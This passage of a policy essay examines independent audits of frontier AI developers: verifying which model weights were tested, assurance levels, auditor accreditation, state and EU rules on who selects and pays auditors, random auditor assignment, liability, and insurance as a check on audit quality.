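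Both methods also work better for fixed tests than for attacks by human testers. A skilled attacker reads each answer before choosing the next attack, so the answers have to leave the enclave, which exposes some of the information it was meant to protect. Proofs also can't replace interviews, because no calculation can show whether staff felt able to delay a launch or whether managers ignored a warning.

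The developer could also test one model and sell another. The commitment identifies the tested weights, but the hospital sends its patient records to a service over the internet and can't see which weights the service uses. To prevent a swap, the developer would have to run the public service in an enclave too, so that customers could check that the hash of its weights matched the one in the audit. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to allow this, but the model would then have to run on secure hardware all the time instead of for one test.

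The check would also have to include the filters, instructions and other software around the model, since a change to any of them can make a safe system unsafe. Even a harmless change alters the hash. The hospital's committee would therefore learn that the system it was buying in June differed from the one the firm tested in March, but would still have to ask someone whether the difference mattered.

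## Accreditation, payment and liability rules for AI auditors

The hospital's committee could hire an auditor to judge whether the May update mattered, but it would need a way to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Researchers have proposed labels and accreditation schemes for this, and California, Illinois and Connecticut passed laws on AI auditing in 2026.

### Labels for the depth of an audit

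Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit supports. At higher levels, the auditor spends longer, has more access and takes less on trust. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Anything the company hides, and gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
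| AAL-2 | Months | Some internal workings, samples of training logs, computing records, staff from several departments | Long-running concealment, and problems in whatever it did not sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Weights, training data, and any document or employee it asks for | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

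Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 "infeasible today". At AAL-4, several teams with no shared dependencies would check the same company, and auditors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering. They intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they thought AAL-4 might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

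For now they recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, so its access probably doesn't meet that standard.

An AAL label would help the hospital's committee a little. If the red team in March had only the access that any customer has, its report would not reach even AAL-1, and the committee could see that without understanding the tests. But the levels mostly describe time and access, and a team could spend four months with a model's weights and still test only ten attacks, each reworded thirty times.

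The proposal also includes an expiry rule, which may be more useful to the committee than the certificate's level. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changed. Under this rule, the hospital's March report would have carried a warning from May. Someone has to watch for changes, and how large a change should trigger a new audit has not yet been agreed.

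### Accrediting the auditor

Labels are unreliable if careless auditors can give themselves high ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that inspects company auditors. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. The PCAOB's record suggests that inspections can improve audits even when clients choose and pay the auditor. A similar board for AI auditors could read attack logs and test whether applicants find planted faults.

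Brundage and colleagues also want limits on how much an auditor earns from one client. Other professions often use 10% or 15% of annual fees as the warning level. An auditor whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven to stay under 15% and ten to stay within 10%, and there may not be ten leading developers. Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit may need to be higher for AI, or that auditors may need to work for smaller AI companies too.

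The accreditation standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies' AI management systems. National accreditation bodies can assess a certifier against it, and in this kind of scheme they usually watch some of its audits in person. This is a real check on the certifier, but the certificate covers how a company organises its AI work, so a company could earn one and still sell a system that recommends a fatal drug dose. The company also chooses and pays its certifier.

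The AI Evaluator Forum has written AEF-1, a standard specifically for evaluations of advanced AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, it bars payment that depends on the result, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and lets them choose their methods. These are minimum conditions for an honest audit, and a firm that meets all of them can still do poor work.

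In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and each developer to admit several evaluation groups, with the same access as its own safety staff. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 fall short of this because they let the company redact reports and approve interviews. Having several evaluators would give readers much stronger evidence if all of them published, but it would make auditor shopping easier if the developer could choose which reports to release.

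### California's two laws

Published accounts disagree about what happened to California's SB 813. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay also carried by the Institute for Law and AI, says that the bill failed. Jefferson Public Radio is inconsistent about whose bill it was, crediting Senator Jerry McNerney in one place and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in another.

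Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the statute, but the summary at the top of that web page describes an older draft. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* names McNerney as the author and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed auditors, as the source of the bill. Bauer-Kahan wrote the companion law, AB 1405.

The original plan did fail. Under the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. In an analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield". Under the law as passed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This better discourages shallow audits, because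 developers gain more from an easy audit when the resulting certificate gives them stronger protection in court.

SB 813 creates a voluntary system for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It requires a state agency to write the designation criteria by January 2028. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Applicants must describe their staff, methods and conflicts of interest. The law doesn't require the agency to test whether applicants can find faults, but the law's criteria are a minimum, so the agency could add such a test. The agency can suspend an IVO for reasons that include misrepresentation, poor records and incompetence.

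*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) sets minimum rules for a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law must first join a public register. Auditors can't assess their own work or assign someone who has worked for the client on the matter under audit in the past year. They must report any important gaps in their access and keep their evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence instead.

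The ten-year rule is valuable because it would let an inspector or a court check years later whether the 300 reported attacks were really only ten. The limits on changing jobs are weaker. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they could start discussing one as soon as it ends. The audit report goes to the client, with no duty to publish it, and the law probably doesn't cover a voluntary red-team assessment like the hospital's.

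Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. An executive order on September 18 moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. California's SB 1119 does require independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

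### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. From January 2028, it requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have proven competence in the safety of such models, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state.

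The audit checks whether the developer follows the safety framework that the law requires it to publish. Since the developer writes the framework, it can pass by making weak commitments and meeting them.

The developer also has a reason to avoid a strict auditor. The law's penalty section, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, lets the attorney general fine a developer that breaks its own framework, and a thorough audit report would be good evidence of a breach. Factories in Gujarat had the same incentive when they chose their own pollution auditors.

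Developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the section sets no penalty for an auditor that does bad work. A developer that skipped its first audit would risk at most $1 million, which is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a single AAL-2 audit costs, and 0.2% of the revenue threshold that brings a developer under the rule. The attorney general might argue that a sham audit doesn't count as an audit, but would first have to detect the sham. Outsiders would have trouble helping with that because auditors' working papers that reach the state are exempt from public records requests.

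### Connecticut, Congress, Europe and the White House

Connecticut's law creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five verification organisations. AI Frontiers reports that these organisations' certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act, a pending bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. AI Frontiers objects that under both schemes the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier.

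The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it agrees to use independent external evaluators for its riskiest models. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant danger, good information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. The developer chooses the evaluators. It can skip external evaluation if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, developers may be able to use the first exception often.

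The White House Accord has no legal force. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

| Rule | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What qualifies the auditor | After a bad audit |
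|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, whatever the result | State designation for expertise and independence | Auditor can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Client | Client | Registration, competent staff, no conflicts of interest | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | Proven competence, no financial interest | Fines for developers only |
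| Connecticut pilot | Developer | Developer | State approval, for up to five bodies | Presumably loss of approval |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer | Developer | A licence | Presumably loss of the licence |
| EU code | Developer | Not specified | Expertise, security, confidentiality | Any penalty falls on the developer |
| White House Accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | No enforceable test | No legal penalty |

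Under all of these rules, the developer still chooses its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

### What California's experts recommended

In his executive order, Newsom also asked four experts how to strengthen the state's laws, and he released their report on November 18. They recommend that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under their proposals, the state would also license auditors and revoke the licences of those without enough independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They also ask the state to consider assigning auditors itself.

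If the state adopted that last idea, it would be the first of these governments to change who selects the auditor, but the recommendation is only to consider it. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. He could still leave this idea out of the legislation.

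In the report, the group also proposes adding a surcharge to the fees developers pay auditors, to fund public computing for researchers. This could discourage deep audits. A 10% surcharge, for example, would add $30,000 to a $300,000 audit and $100,000 to a $1 million one, giving developers who can choose another reason to buy the cheaper audit. A levy on developers' revenue would raise the money without that effect.

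Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Assessors may then find it harder to win support inside the company for deeper changes. If testing became compulsory, developers that now invite auditors in to find faults could start to treat the work as paperwork.

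### The argument over private verifiers

The IVO laws grew out of an older proposal. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who was one of California's four experts, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described "regulatory markets" in 2023. In such a market, government decides how safe AI has to be and licenses private regulators, which compete to oversee developers. Dean Ball, a policy writer, compares the arrangement to bank supervision and has argued for his own version, which Fathom turned into model legislation.

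Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the people who build it, and that detailed rules go out of date quickly. Private verifiers can hire specialists and change their tests as models change. Supporters expect competition to push verifiers towards better tests, and the threat of losing a licence to stop them from competing by being lenient.

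Like the clawback scheme in *Both eyes open*, this works only if the government discovers what the verifiers missed.

The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, predicts that competing verifiers would offer the minimum that government demands and compete on speed and cost. Credit-rating agencies also had government approval, and the penalties for their inflated ratings came too late and were too small to matter. Scholl adds that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000. Some AI customers might see minimal oversight as a selling point because much of the harm would fall on others, whereas people who buy buildings usually want strict fire codes.

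Scholl is probably right when the developer chooses the verifier and nobody checks the verifier's work, but the "always" in the article's subtitle is too strong. Some of Gujarat's factories hired accurate auditors even under the old system, apparently because the regulator could tell which auditors to believe. A government that tested whether verifiers could find planted faults could give honest developers a similar reason to hire a strict verifier.

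The sanctions a licence allows also matter. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Under Fathom's proposal, Scholl points out, the verifier's only real sanction is to withdraw certification, which also means losing a client.

### Pooled payment and random assignment

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank, suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic also supports.

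Yearly AAL-2 audits of ten developers would have a manageable cost of around $10 million, at Brundage and colleagues' estimate of about $1 million per audit. For comparison, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year just to run an early version of the auditor register.

Pooling does little if the developer still chooses the auditor, because the developer then decides who receives the pool's money. Auditors would also still depend on developers for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so they will be invited back.

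Random assignment prevents the audited company from choosing its auditor, as it did in Gujarat. In the earlier example of auditor shopping, an unsafe system had a 49% chance of a mistaken pass when the developer could try three auditors. Random assignment to one auditor would cut that chance to 20%, provided that customers and regulators ignore any other report the developer buys.

Scholl objects that a lottery destroys the competition that is supposed to improve auditing. This is true of a lottery that gives every firm an equal chance. If a state assigned 30 audits among ten firms this way, each firm would expect three audits however good it was. But the state could give each firm one lottery ticket for every planted fault it finds in a shared test. If all ten firms found three faults, each would still expect three audits. If one firm improved and found six, it would hold 6 of the 33 tickets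 and expect about 5.5 audits. Firms would therefore compete to find faults. The state would need to deduct tickets for false alarms, and the scheme would be only as good as the planted faults.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a lottery would make developers show their training methods to firms they did not choose and may not trust. Very few auditors are also qualified to examine an unreleased model, so a developer could guess which one would be assigned and stay on good terms with all of them. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to payment by the auditee by the end of 2026. California's recommendation to consider state assignment is partial progress, but no government has made state assignment law for AI.

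### Making the auditor pay for mistakes

None of the three California and Illinois laws gives the hospital a new right to sue a careless auditor. Illinois expressly rules out private lawsuits under its act. The hospital may still be able to sue under ordinary negligence law, though this could be difficult if it has no contract with the auditor.

SB 813 might expose bad auditors indirectly, through lawsuits. If a developer is sued over a fatal dose and offers its audit as evidence of care, the plaintiffs' lawyers have a strong incentive to show that the audit was shallow. They could hire an expert to read the attack log, which would be a thorough check but would happen only after a death.

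Heavier liability could drive auditors out of business. Suppose that after a deep audit a model still has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage. An auditor that had to pay for any such disaster, whether or not it had been careless, would face an expected cost of $1 million a year, more than the fee for an AAL-1 audit. Making it pay only for negligence would be fairer, but courts would need a standard for competent work. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practice, but AI auditing has little established best practice so far.

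### What an insurer would have to know

AI Frontiers argues for compulsory liability insurance in place of verifiers that developers hire. An insurer that misjudges a developer's risk loses its own money, so it should want an accurate audit. It could choose the auditor itself, or charge a higher premium to a developer that refuses access.

To reward good audits, the insurer needs to know how much each auditor's work reduces claims. For common losses, it can learn this from experience. In the hospital example, the yearly chance of an incident is 1% after a deep audit and 5% after a shallow one, so 56 years of cover without a claim are ten times as likely with deep audits as with shallow ones. An insurer with 56 hospitals could gather that much evidence in a single year if their risks were independent.

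Disasters are too rare for an insurer to judge audit quality from claims. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1% after good audits and 0.5% after bad ones, the insurer needs about 574 years of cover without a claim before that record is ten times as likely under good audits as under bad ones. With ten developers as clients, that takes about 57 years, and by then every model and probably every auditor will have changed.

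The insurer would therefore have to price audits from other evidence. It could ask for auditors' scores on planted faults, repeat a sample of their tests, and collect reports of near misses, which are far more common than disasters. It would also need to know how much customers use each model, since ten near misses in a million uses are more worrying than ten in a billion. Illinois will collect reports of critical safety incidents, but its definition covers few near misses, and from 2029 it will publish only anonymous totals, so an insurer would have to require the details in its own contracts.

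Compulsory insurance gives insurers a reason to demand deep audits of catastrophic risks only if the policies are large enough. Otherwise, even an insurer that could judge audits perfectly might settle for a cheap one. Suppose a better audit costs $500,000 more and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. It prevents an average of $4 million in damage a year, but if the policy pays out at most $100 million, it saves the insurer only $400,000, which is less than the extra cost of the audit.

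Large policies may be hard to find because one fault in a model can affect all its customers at once. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, the average total is $10 million a year. The insurer pays close to that in most years if the losses are independent, but if they all come from the same fault, it pays $1 billion in an average of one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest. It then has to hold far more money in reserve and charge customers for that. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule on those requests quickly.

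Developers could also shop for a lax insurer. An insurer that covered ten developers, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster, would have a 61% chance of going ten years without a major claim. During that time it could undercut more careful rivals and report higher profits. Financial regulators can limit the danger by making insurers hold enough capital to pay major claims, but to set that amount they too would need to know how good the audits were.
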